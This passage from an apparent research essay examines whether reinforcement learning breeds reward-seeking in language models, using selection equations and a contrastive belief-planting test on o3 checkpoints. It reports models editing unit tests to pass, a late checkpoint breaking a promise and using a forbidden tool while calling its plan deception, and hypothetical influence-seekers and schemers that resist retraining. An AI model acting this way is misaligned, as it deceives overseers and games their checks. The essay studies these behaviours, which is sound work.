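The same model can also be applied to motives. Geodesic compares an "aligned" way of thinking with a "misaligned" one that succeeds just as often in training but leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Since the reward depends only on the result, whichever motive starts out more common comes to dominate. Runs with different starting motives look identical in training and differ only on new tasks. Geodesic stresses that this is an illustration and does not prove that language models behave the same way. Its model has only one task, and the results may depend on how the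 model turns scores into probabilities.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a language model that matches this description. They finetuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 example answers to play two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B". Bob did the reverse. After finetuning, the model chose each character about half the time.

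The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of a particular name. The model came to choose Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. The pattern also held when the researchers distinguished the characters by the language they reasoned in, English for one and Chinese for the other, instead of by name.

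In this experiment, reinforcement learning selected one of the characters already in the model, along with that character's other habits. If a model's reward-seeking side did better in training than its other sides, a similar process could bring it out in every context. But the researchers had constructed two distinct characters, and an ordinary model's motives may be much harder to separate. Training also favoured Alice because she earned more reward, so the result doesn't test the prediction about equal rewards.

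*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) gives some evidence from more ordinary training. It compares an agent taught only to imitate actions with one also taught to predict what the environment will return. The two had similar benchmark scores and began reinforcement learning with similar rewards, but under the same GRPO procedure, the agent taught to predict the environment finished with a higher reward and kept more variety in its choices. So models that look alike before reinforcement learning can develop differently during it, and any tendency to reason about graders might also develop differently.

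### New abilities or sharper ones

These toy models assume that every strategy is present at the start. Researchers who study what reinforcement learning adds to a language model disagree about whether that is true of real training.

Yue and colleagues argued that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so pass@256 reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO and got these results on the training problems:

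| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training made the model four times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve given many attempts. On new problems of the same kind, the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. A similarly trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition within the sampling limit. Before training, it had solved 23, including all of those 19.

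Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score in mathematics, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. They saw similar results in coding, where guessing is much harder. They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though this check used only two problems.

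Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions and to pretraining. There are so many possible sequences of text that a language model trained from scratch would almost never find a reward. Pretraining solves this, but it also keeps the model close to what it already writes, because answers far from that are usually nonsense and score zero. AlphaGo Zero has far fewer possible actions and no pretrained behaviour to stay close to.

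The 450-step run was small by current standards. It used 1,024 rollouts per step, or about 460,000 in total. Beam's run used over 200 times as many. A behaviour with a starting probability of 1 in a million would probably not have appeared in the smaller run but would have appeared about 100 times in the larger one. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that the model's capabilities kept improving with more reinforcement learning and showed no sign of levelling off. This is compatible with either view, because first-attempt scores can rise for a long time before they reach the scores the original model could achieve with many attempts.

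Other researchers have reached more optimistic conclusions, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Some find that reinforcement learning does improve reasoning when the reasoning is assessed as well as the final answer. Others find that longer and more carefully controlled training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

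Cai and colleagues' experiments partly support both sides. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then tried a method that finds problems the model can barely solve or cannot solve in 256 attempts. A stronger "teacher" model supplies worked solutions to about 20 of these, the model learns to imitate them, and reinforcement learning follows. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the original models. This shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the teacher introduced the new reasoning and reinforcement learning made it reliable.

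*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets around the limits of sampling without using worked solutions from a teacher. It edits an agent's past attempts, for example by removing unnecessary steps or returning to the point just before a mistake, and trains on the improved versions. The agent could in principle have produced these improved versions itself, but would rarely have done so.

*Reach or Solve?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of improved skill. It copies 115 situations partway through household tasks and gives each one to two agents, one trained only on examples and the other with reinforcement learning. Each agent gets two more actions. The first agent finished 56.5% of the tasks and the second 95.7%. In one situation, the agent was holding a pencil; the first agent looked around, while the second walked to a shelf and put the pencil there. Because both agents started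 from the same situations, the second agent's advantage doesn't come only from reaching easier ones. Yue and colleagues would ask whether the first agent would have succeeded with many more attempts, which the comparison doesn't test.

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities, a model will become a reward-seeker only if it already reasons about graders at some detectable rate, and its developers could look for this before training. They would need many samples. Finding no examples in 1,000 samples shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%, and at that rate a million rollouts would still contain about 3,000 examples. Sharpening can also change behaviour a great deal, as the rise in first-attempt scores from 9.9% to 42.5% shows.

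If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, new ways of reasoning about graders could appear partway through training. Developers would then have to test the model during training as well as before it. A teacher model's worked solutions could also introduce such reasoning, much as DeepSeek-R1's answers may have taught Olmo 3 to mention tests.

The two views differ less than they seem to when a behaviour has several steps. Suppose an agent opens the test file in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts, and when it does, it writes code tailored to those tests 1 time in 1,000. It would initially do both in 1 rollout in a million, so a check of 10,000 samples would have a 1% chance of finding the combination. But opening the file also helps with ordinary programming, and training might raise the rate of opening it to 1 in 2 for that reason alone. The combination would then appear in 1 of every 2,000 rollouts,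 even though training had not yet reinforced the tailored code.

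## Which strategies training favours in one game and across many tasks

Once a behaviour appears in rollouts, even as rarely as 1 in 2,000, whether it spreads depends on how much reward it earns compared with the policy's other behaviours. The *behavioural selection model* uses this to predict which motives training will produce. It treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. In a coding model, one pattern might check the code against the instructions, while another looks for signs of what the tests cover. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it causes earns reward, so the pattern's final influence depends on both that reward and its initial strength.

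### How fast a trait spreads

Biologists use the *replicator equation* to describe how natural selection changes a population. Here the population consists of rollouts. As before, p is the share of them with some trait, s is their average reward, ℓ is that of the others, and R is the overall average. Under the replicator equation, the share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its reward exceeds the average:

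dp/dt = p·(s − R)

Since s − R = (1 − p)(s − ℓ), this is the same as

dp/dt = p·(1 − p)·(s − ℓ).

The equation becomes simpler in terms of the log-odds, L = log(p/(1 − p)). A small change in p changes L by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the factors of p cancel and leave

dL/dt = s − ℓ.

The log-odds of a trait therefore grow at a rate equal to its skill gap. A trait that starts in 0.1% of rollouts has log-odds of about −6.9, and it reaches a 50% share when its log-odds reach zero. With a skill gap of 0.2, that takes 6.9/0.2 ≈ 35 units of training, where one unit raises the log-odds by 1 if the gap is 1. With a gap of zero, the trait's share stays at 0.1%.

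| Starting probability | Units to reach 50%, gap of 0.2 | Units to reach 50%, gap of 0.05 | Gap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 44 | never |
| 0.1% | 35 | 138 | never |
| 0.0001% | 69 | 276 | never |

Making the trait a thousand times rarer at the start only doubles the time, from 35 units to 69, while making the gap a quarter as large quadruples it. The growth is also easy to miss at first, because the trait still appears in only 5% of rollouts after 20 of the 35 units.

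*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that this kind of selection has the same algebra as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, and selection multiplies the odds of a trait by a factor that depends on reward. The trait's starting probability corresponds to the prior. With a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting model, the trait's odds under the best policy are exp((s − ℓ)/β) times their starting value. Without the penalty, they are exp((s − ℓ)·t) times their starting value after t units of the replicator equation. The penalty therefore allows about as much change as 1/β units of unpenalised training. With β = 0.1, that is ten units, enough to take the trait in the example from 0.1% to 0.7%.

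How much a low starting probability protects against a trait depends heavily on the training algorithm, because not every algorithm follows the replicator equation. Geodesic's model in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* adjusts a separate score for each action by plain gradient ascent. With two actions, this multiplies the growth rate of the log-odds by 2p(1 − p). At a share of 0.1%, growth is 500 times slower than under the replicator equation because so few rollouts contain the trait, and reaching 50% takes about 2,500 units instead of 35. GRPO's large advantages for rare successes offset part of this slowdown.

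The replicator equation also predicts how fast the average reward rises. If s and ℓ stay fixed, the rate is p(1 − p)(s − ℓ)², so learning is fastest when both kinds of rollout are common and their rewards differ a lot. *Beam Model Technical Report* tested a related equation on gains in reward. The correlation was 0.79 across 318 runs, so the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation between runs, which is good for an equation with one fitted constant. But this is only indirect evidence about reward-seeking, because two runs could gain the same reward while quite different motives spread.

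The equation also can't explain some failures. With s and ℓ fixed, the average reward can never fall, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* describes training in which accuracy rises for a while and then drops abruptly, across two model families and five training recipes. It attributes the drop to training itself, which concentrates nearly all the probability for each prompt on a single strategy until the model has too few strategies left to solve varied problems. If that is right, selection can keep strengthening the leading strategy after this has stopped helping.

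### Why the gap is zero in Go

A Go program that spent some of its thinking time on how its games are scored would not find better moves that way, because the scoring never changes and is already built into the search. It would also have less time for reading the board, so the skill gap is at best zero. If the lost time lowers the expected result by 0.02, a habit of thinking about scoring that starts in 10% of games falls to 0.2% of games after 200 units.

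AlphaGo Zero's network learns moves by copying the search, so the replicator equation describes it only loosely. But copying doesn't strengthen a pattern that doesn't help to find better moves either. The program's rise from random play shows that selection in Go is very strong, and all of it favours patterns about the board.

### Skills that improve at different speeds

The toy model in *Physics of RL* lets both s and ℓ improve with practice. Meinke calls them *conditional skills* because each measures how well the policy does when it reasons about reward or when it doesn't. Each skill's *learnability* sets how fast it improves, and its improvement is also proportional to the share of rollouts that use it. Both skills can reach the same maximum, so a perfect score is possible with or without reasoning about reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, extends the idea to motives in general,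 saying that when a behaviour is highly rewarded, the model becomes more skilled at it and the motive behind it strengthens at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on.

Reward-seeking can come to dominate in a single environment if it starts with a higher reward and direct skill at the task improves too slowly to catch up, or if it starts without an advantage but improves much faster. One commenter on the essay suggests it might improve faster because a model that thinks explicitly about reward may be more likely to try effective strategies and to apply what it learns in other contexts. But the same commenter thinks it quite plausible that narrower motives do better, because they make the best strategy for a particular task easier to think of.

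A simplified model shows how quickly the advantage of reward-seeking can fade. Reward-seeking rollouts score close to the maximum from the start, while other rollouts start 0.2 lower. Practice on the task shrinks this gap at a rate of 10% per unit of training. If the log-odds of reward-seeking grow at a rate equal to the gap, they can never grow by more than 0.2/0.1 = 2 in total. Reward-seeking that starts in 0.1% of rollouts therefore never exceeds about 0.7%, however long training continues.

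### Transfer between environments

Training on one task also changes what a model does on others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* gives a precise way to describe this for pairs of rollouts. If an update strengthens rollout j with advantage Aⱼ, the log-probability of rollout i changes by approximately

η · Aⱼ · Kᵢⱼ

where η is the learning rate and Kᵢⱼ measures how far the two rollouts' gradients point in the same direction. If K is positive, rewarding one rollout makes the other more likely. The researchers compared correct answers to mathematics problems from a Qwen model. Answers that used the same solution method had much more positive values of K than answers that used different methods, which were weakly or negatively linked. So a way of solving a problem does seem to be something that training can strengthen as a unit. They compared answers to the same problem, however,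 and reward-seeking would have to transfer between different tasks.

*Physics of RL* assumes three kinds of transfer between environments. Practice in one can increase the tendency to reason about reward in another, improve the skill of acting on that reasoning, or improve direct skill. In Meinke's first case, all environments are equally similar, so they behave like a single environment in which everything is learned faster. The speed-up grows with the number of environments.

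For instance, suppose 10% of each environment's gain in grader reasoning transfers to every other environment, but only 1% of its gain in direct skill does. With 100 environments, grader reasoning grows 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as it would with one, and direct skill grows about twice as fast. A strategy that would lose in a single environment can therefore dominate across 100. Meinke calls the number of environments at which it starts to dominate the *critical diversity*.

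Critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer. In the toy model, the relationship is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the trait's starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. Even a very low starting probability therefore doesn't guarantee protection against reward-seeking if developers keep adding environments.

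Some real environments are more alike than others, so Meinke also ran simulations that placed each environment at a random point in an abstract space, with more transfer between environments that were closer together. He tried two arrangements in four dimensions and one in 100 dimensions, and drew the starting skills, starting tendencies and learnabilities at random. More diversity still led to more reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking brought an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skill did. Nobody has measured whether those two conditions hold in a large training run.

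Meinke calls several of his assumptions unrealistic. He sorts every rollout into reward-seeking or not, adds up transfers linearly, and treats reward-seeking as a single quantity. He also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a model that is reasoning about the grader. In practice, a model that has learned to write good Python can use that skill either to do the task or to satisfy the grader. Meinke notes that allowing this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. But if skills learned from satisfying a grader also improved ordinary work, the gap would close sooner.

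He doubts that studying existing training runs could settle such questions, because too many things change at once. Instead he proposes small experiments in which researchers finetune a model to have a known skill gap and a higher starting probability of reward-seeking. They would train it in each environment separately, measure how much the training carries over to the others, and then train it on several environments together. If the toy model is right, adding environments should let reward-seeking dominate from a lower starting probability.

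### A fixed amount of training

Meinke trains until the skills stop improving, so adding environments also adds training. But developers usually have a limited training budget, so more tasks mean less practice on each. This is another reason to expect general strategies to do well.

Take the earlier example, in which the gap starts at 0.2 and shrinks at a rate of 10% per unit of practice on a task. Now there are 100 units of training in total, divided equally among N tasks. Direct skill doesn't transfer at all, while reward-seeking transfers completely and needs no practice on a new task. After t units in total, each task has had t/N units, so the gap is 0.2·exp(−0.1·t/N). Adding this up over the whole run gives a gain in log-odds of

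2N·(1 − exp(−10/N)).

For a trait that starts at 0.1%, the replicator equation then gives these results:

| Tasks | Units per task | Gap at the end | Final share of reward-seeking rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | almost 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 33 | 0.007 | 25% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.03 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.07 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.18 | over 99.9% |

When a model trains on one task, direct skill earns as much reward as reward-seeking early in training, and reward-seeking then stops becoming more common. A model trained on 100 tasks has barely begun to learn any of them directly, so reward-seeking keeps most of its advantage throughout training.

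The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Under Geodesic's slower rule, 100 units would not be enough, however many tasks there were. If training continued until the skills stopped improving, reaching 50% would take about 250 tasks from a starting probability of 0.1%, and about 2,500 from 0.01%. This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales, like Meinke's.

Skills for doing a task directly also transfer to other tasks. A thousand coding tasks in the same language, with the same style of unit test, share so many skills that they may amount to only a few distinct tasks. If developers use only a handful of kinds of grader, a model could also learn one habit for each kind and gain little from a general concept of reward. Diversity may also lower the reward of reward-seeking rollouts, because an unfamiliar grader is harder to guess. The argument that training across many tasks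 favours reward-seeking works only if reasoning about graders carries over to new tasks better than ordinary competence does. That seems plausible for tasks with unusual formats or scoring rules and doubtful for ordinary programming.

### Measuring the pressures

The replicator equation covers only one way for a trait to spread, which is by earning more reward. A trait can also become more common as a side effect of other learning. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* sets out the Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology that separates the two causes:

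Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄

Here z is 1 for a rollout with the trait and 0 for one without, w is the weight that training gives each rollout, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when rollouts with the trait get more weight. The other term measures *transmission*, the change in the trait itself from one round to the next.

Suppose 10% of rollouts have the trait and get a weight of 1.2, while the others get a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.02, so selection raises the share to 0.12/1.02 ≈ 11.8%. If something learned on another task also gives the trait to 5% of the other rollouts, the share becomes (0.12 + 0.045)/1.02 ≈ 16.2%. Someone who saw only the rise from 10% to 16.2% might conclude that this task strongly rewarded the trait, when most of the increase came from learning on the other task.

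In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework with a similar purpose for language-model training. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. Developers could then address the pressure behind a misaligned trait that is spreading. The team verified the framework empirically on more than one reinforcement-learning pipeline.

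The evidence on whether reward-seeking spreads in real training runs is mixed. Sensitivity to beliefs about the grader tended to grow during o3's training, but vigji did not find this in Olmo 3. A selection model can explain both results if Olmo's training had fewer kinds of grader, a smaller skill gap or a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. But this explanation could fit either outcome, so it is weak until someone measures these quantities first and uses them to predict the result.

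### General skills that are not reward-seeking

A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with reward. If diverse training favours whatever transfers between tasks, it may produce a model that reads carefully and calculates correctly rather than one that seeks reward.

Reward-seeking competes with other general motives, such as doing what the user wants, and not with arithmetic. A rollout can contain both arithmetic and reward-seeking, and better arithmetic raises s and ℓ by the same amount. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes general motives as high-level features that stay the same across environments and influence the features that select individual tokens. It argues that exploration determines which of these motives the reward function evaluates. If a model nearly always starts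 from a wish to help, training will therefore mostly reinforce that wish.

Some evidence suggests that good motives can transfer. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated an OpenAI experiment by training the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The model improved in areas the training didn't cover and became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a bad persona. The effects were much weaker in other models. The researchers attribute this mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. The experiment rewarded good traits directly, so it doesn't show whether those traits would persist if graders sometimes rewarded something else.

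How long a good motive lasts in the simple model depends on how often the graders are wrong. In the earlier example, the user and the grader want opposite things on 10% of tasks, so serving the grader has a skill gap of 0.1. Reward-seeking then takes about 69 units to grow from 0.1% to 50%. If developers improve the graders until they are wrong on only 1% of tasks, it takes about 690 units. Greater diversity has little effect on these times, because the wish to help is itself a general strategy. So the argument from diversity is much stronger against narrow habits than against a model that already tries to work out what people want.

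### The cost of thinking about reward

Reasoning about a grader uses tokens and time that could have gone into the task. If this lowers reward by 0.02 on every task, the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.08 when graders are wrong 10% of the time. When they are wrong 1% of the time, it falls from 0.01 to −0.01, and training makes reward-seeking rarer.

The commenter who pointed out that reward-seeking takes effort also saw that learning a separate skill for every environment does too, so one general strategy may take less effort if it performs just as well everywhere. But if reward-seeking depends on direct skill in each environment anyway, a model would do better to put all its effort into that skill. A coding model that has guessed exactly what the hidden tests check still has to write code that passes them. The guess helps only where the tests check for something a competent programmer wouldn't have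 done anyway.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a reward-seeking model could also store the results of most of its reasoning about reward and act on them without repeating it. A length penalty might then remove the written reasoning but not the behaviour, making reward-seeking harder to find by reading transcripts. The model would still count as reward-seeking if new information about its grader changed its behaviour.

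### Other motives that fit the same training

Even if training favours a general motive that is focused on scoring well, the motive may not be reward-seeking in the usual sense. Redwood Research argues that reward-seekers have no special status among "fitness-seekers", the wider family of motives that aim at reward, at being reinforced or at something close to these. The standard case wants a high total reward for the current episode. A "return-on-the-action" seeker cares only about the quantity that reinforces its present action, which is the *return*:

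Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return. The two motives then lead to identical behaviour, so selection cannot tell them apart. They separate when rewards arrive at different times. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1.5 ten steps later adds only 1.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.52 to the present action's return. An agent that wants return would rather have a reward of 1 now, while one that wants the highest total for the episode would wait. Redwood Research thinks the first kind of agent may be less likely to attempt a takeover, which would be nearly impossible in one action.

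An *influence-seeker* wants its current motivations to keep shaping the model's behaviour after release. It will give up reward now if collecting it would lead developers to retrain or replace the model. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated container. In theory, a model that cares only about reward in the current episode would set its reward to the maximum if it believed the offer, which would reveal its motive. An influence-seeker would decline. If developers then trained against accepting the offer, they might remove the reward-seekers and end up with influence-seekers, or with reward-seekers that no longer trust the offer.

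Two other kinds of policy can score just as highly. A schemer pursues influence as a means to some long-term goal, and a patchwork of narrower motives can add up to nearly the same behaviour in training. Redwood Research suggests that training might favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to keep track of a further goal that it never gets to act on during training, and unused reasoning may fade. Simplicity arguments like this one are hard to check. The replicator equation can't show which motive training favours, because two motives that earn equal rewards keep the relative odds they started with.

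In Go, these motives would all lead to the same moves, because the final result is both the episode's reward and the target for the value estimate at every position. A new network replaces the old one by beating it, so even a network that wanted to remain in use would have to play to win. For language models, however, training rewards answers, developers compare checkpoints on separate evaluations, and some versions are never released, so a policy can do well at one of these stages and badly at another.

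Some models already reason about effects beyond the current episode. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how training on its present actions would change later versions of itself. It sometimes reasons that training might reinforce a misaligned action, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had tried to elicit this, and the environments did not mention training. The goals it protects appear to be ones it believes its developers share, so this is not evidence of a misaligned motive. But a model that reasons this way could accept a lower reward in one episode to influence what it becomes, and a measure of reward-seeking within the episode could miss this.

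## Tests for reward-seeking in trained language models

A selection model can suggest which motives training favours, but finding out which motive a particular model has takes a separate test, because a reward-seeker behaves well whenever its grader rewards good behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a coding model that could pass its unit tests by writing the expected answers into the code, but refrains because a grader would probably catch this. Its work looks like that of a model that does what the user asked, but Meinke expects it to misbehave once it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool.

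### Why new test cases may not expose it

Researchers usually expose a wrong motive by changing the situation. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, and training with the coin in many different places should correct it.

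Adding training tasks that call for unusual behaviour may not work against reward-seeking. If developers reward that behaviour, a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will produce it too, so training will not penalise the reward-seeker.

A researcher could instead state in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things. Some o3 checkpoints follow such hints, as in the experiment with odd and even numbers, but a capable model may recognise the set-up as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, a model suspected that the stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. Both models appear to put people ahead of the grader, but the first was trying to satisfy an imagined grader other than the one described in the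 prompt.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by planting the belief with synthetic document finetuning, so the model already holds it when it reads the task. Their early experiments failed because they planted a belief about only one authority at a time. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The model started to write comprehensions because it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the shift whom it was trying to please.

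The contrastive test gives the model two authorities that disagree. The researchers make two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then solve the same coding problems, and the researchers count how often each writes comprehensions. Some invented numbers show what different models would do:

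| The model's habit | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Gives both equal weight | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ignores both | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A model that never recalls the documents while coding would also have a gap of zero, so a large positive gap is much easier to interpret than a small one.

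The documents come from a fictional world in which people care deeply about coding style. In one, a speaker at a company meeting reports that OpenAI's leadership regards double quotation marks as a matter of core values. Each belief has about 4,600 documents, and each copy of the model trains on two sets, one for each authority. Højmark and colleagues matched the sets in length, variety and tone. The documents describe what each authority wants but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model could then learn to imitate that system regardless of the model's own motives.

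They also left out the tags and ordinary web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used, because with these included, the models could state the new beliefs when asked but often failed to use them in coding. Leaving out the tags and web pages makes it slightly easier for the model to recognise a belief as planted, though a scan of all the rollouts found no clear case of a model doubting a planted belief.

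### The log-odds gap

A difference in percentage points can be misleading when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. If a model uses double quotes 98% of the time, even a strong preference for them can add only two points. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare log-odds. Let R₁ be how often a style appears when the grader prefers it and the other authority opposes it, and R₂ how often it appears when the preferences are reversed. The gap is

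Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) ).

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 98% to about 98.7%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make the gap infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. A style that never appears in 300 samples then gets a rate of 1/302.

The tests use three style choices that have little to do with whether code is correct: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and catching errors or stopping on them. The authorities are the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, which serves as a control because a model has no obvious reason to follow it.

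### Checking the test on models with known aims

To find out whether the gap reflects a model's real aim, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. For each version, they placed the original model in workspaces whose files contained conflicting wishes, told it whose wishes to follow, and kept the rollouts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own goal, and trained the version on the results.

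On short Python problems, the test identified the right authority for all three versions. When the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader over users, although training had moved it towards users compared with the original gpt-oss-120b. The original already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its new aim less reliably than the other two versions.

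This result suggests that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than those about users, every model would appear to favour the grader. The same bias would affect both an early and a late checkpoint, so it is less likely to explain a difference between them. The three versions are only a partial check, because a small amount of imitation training may produce a shallower motive than months of reinforcement learning would.

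### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. With three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, they needed 36 finetuned models for each checkpoint, or 144 in all. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten involved ethical pressure, such as a request to falsify a compliance report, but here they scored only the style of the code.

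The average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other authorities, while the gaps among the other three changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints therefore did not just become more willing to follow any authority in the documents. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a broken promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets, one of which had more realistic programming exercises.

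Better recall of the documents could produce part of this pattern. If the early checkpoint already slightly favoured the grader but rarely recalled the documents, a later checkpoint with the same preference and better recall would show a larger grader gap, while gaps near zero would stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues considered this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

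They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other taught the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with the log-odds gap calculated from these rates:

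| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even though it believed the leadership wanted the opposite. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so someone who tested it only under that belief might have considered it trustworthy.

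Before this finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Documents describing a grader who rewards finished tasks hardly changed its behaviour, while those describing a grader who rewards honesty changed it greatly. This is what we would expect if the model already assumed that graders reward finished work. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient.

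Some of the model's reasoning fits this interpretation. In one rollout, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an unfinished task, described its own plan as deception, and used the forbidden tool. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't indicate how often the model reasons this way. They found a similar difference between the checkpoints on a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a report.

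### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the unit test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in this training, so the models served as an independent check on the method.

In gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5, and that gpt-oss-120b reasoned more openly about reward.

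A model could cheat from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without caring how anyone scores its loops. The documents also never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned. The large rise in gpt-oss-120b therefore suggests that it learned something broader than how to edit test files. The evidence for this is much weaker in Kimi K2.5. Its small gaps are hard to compare with those of gpt-oss-120b because the researchers reused documents about OpenAI's leadership and grader, which a model from another company has less reason to care about.

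### No effect in Olmo 3

vigji tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3's published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, as a project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety. In December 2026, vigji reported that the effect did not replicate, and released the code, documents, finetuned models and outputs for others to check.

The two training runs may really have had different effects, for instance if Olmo's covered fewer kinds of task. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, also released experimental runs that covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Commercial laboratories probably use many more kinds of task and grader in training, though o3's full list is not public.

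Training length could matter too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a comparison between the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think and its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think. Both models had the same training data, but Olmo 3.1 Think had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning and mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. Such remarks are not reward-seeking, but if they can double that late in training, sensitivity to the grader might also appear only after a longer run.

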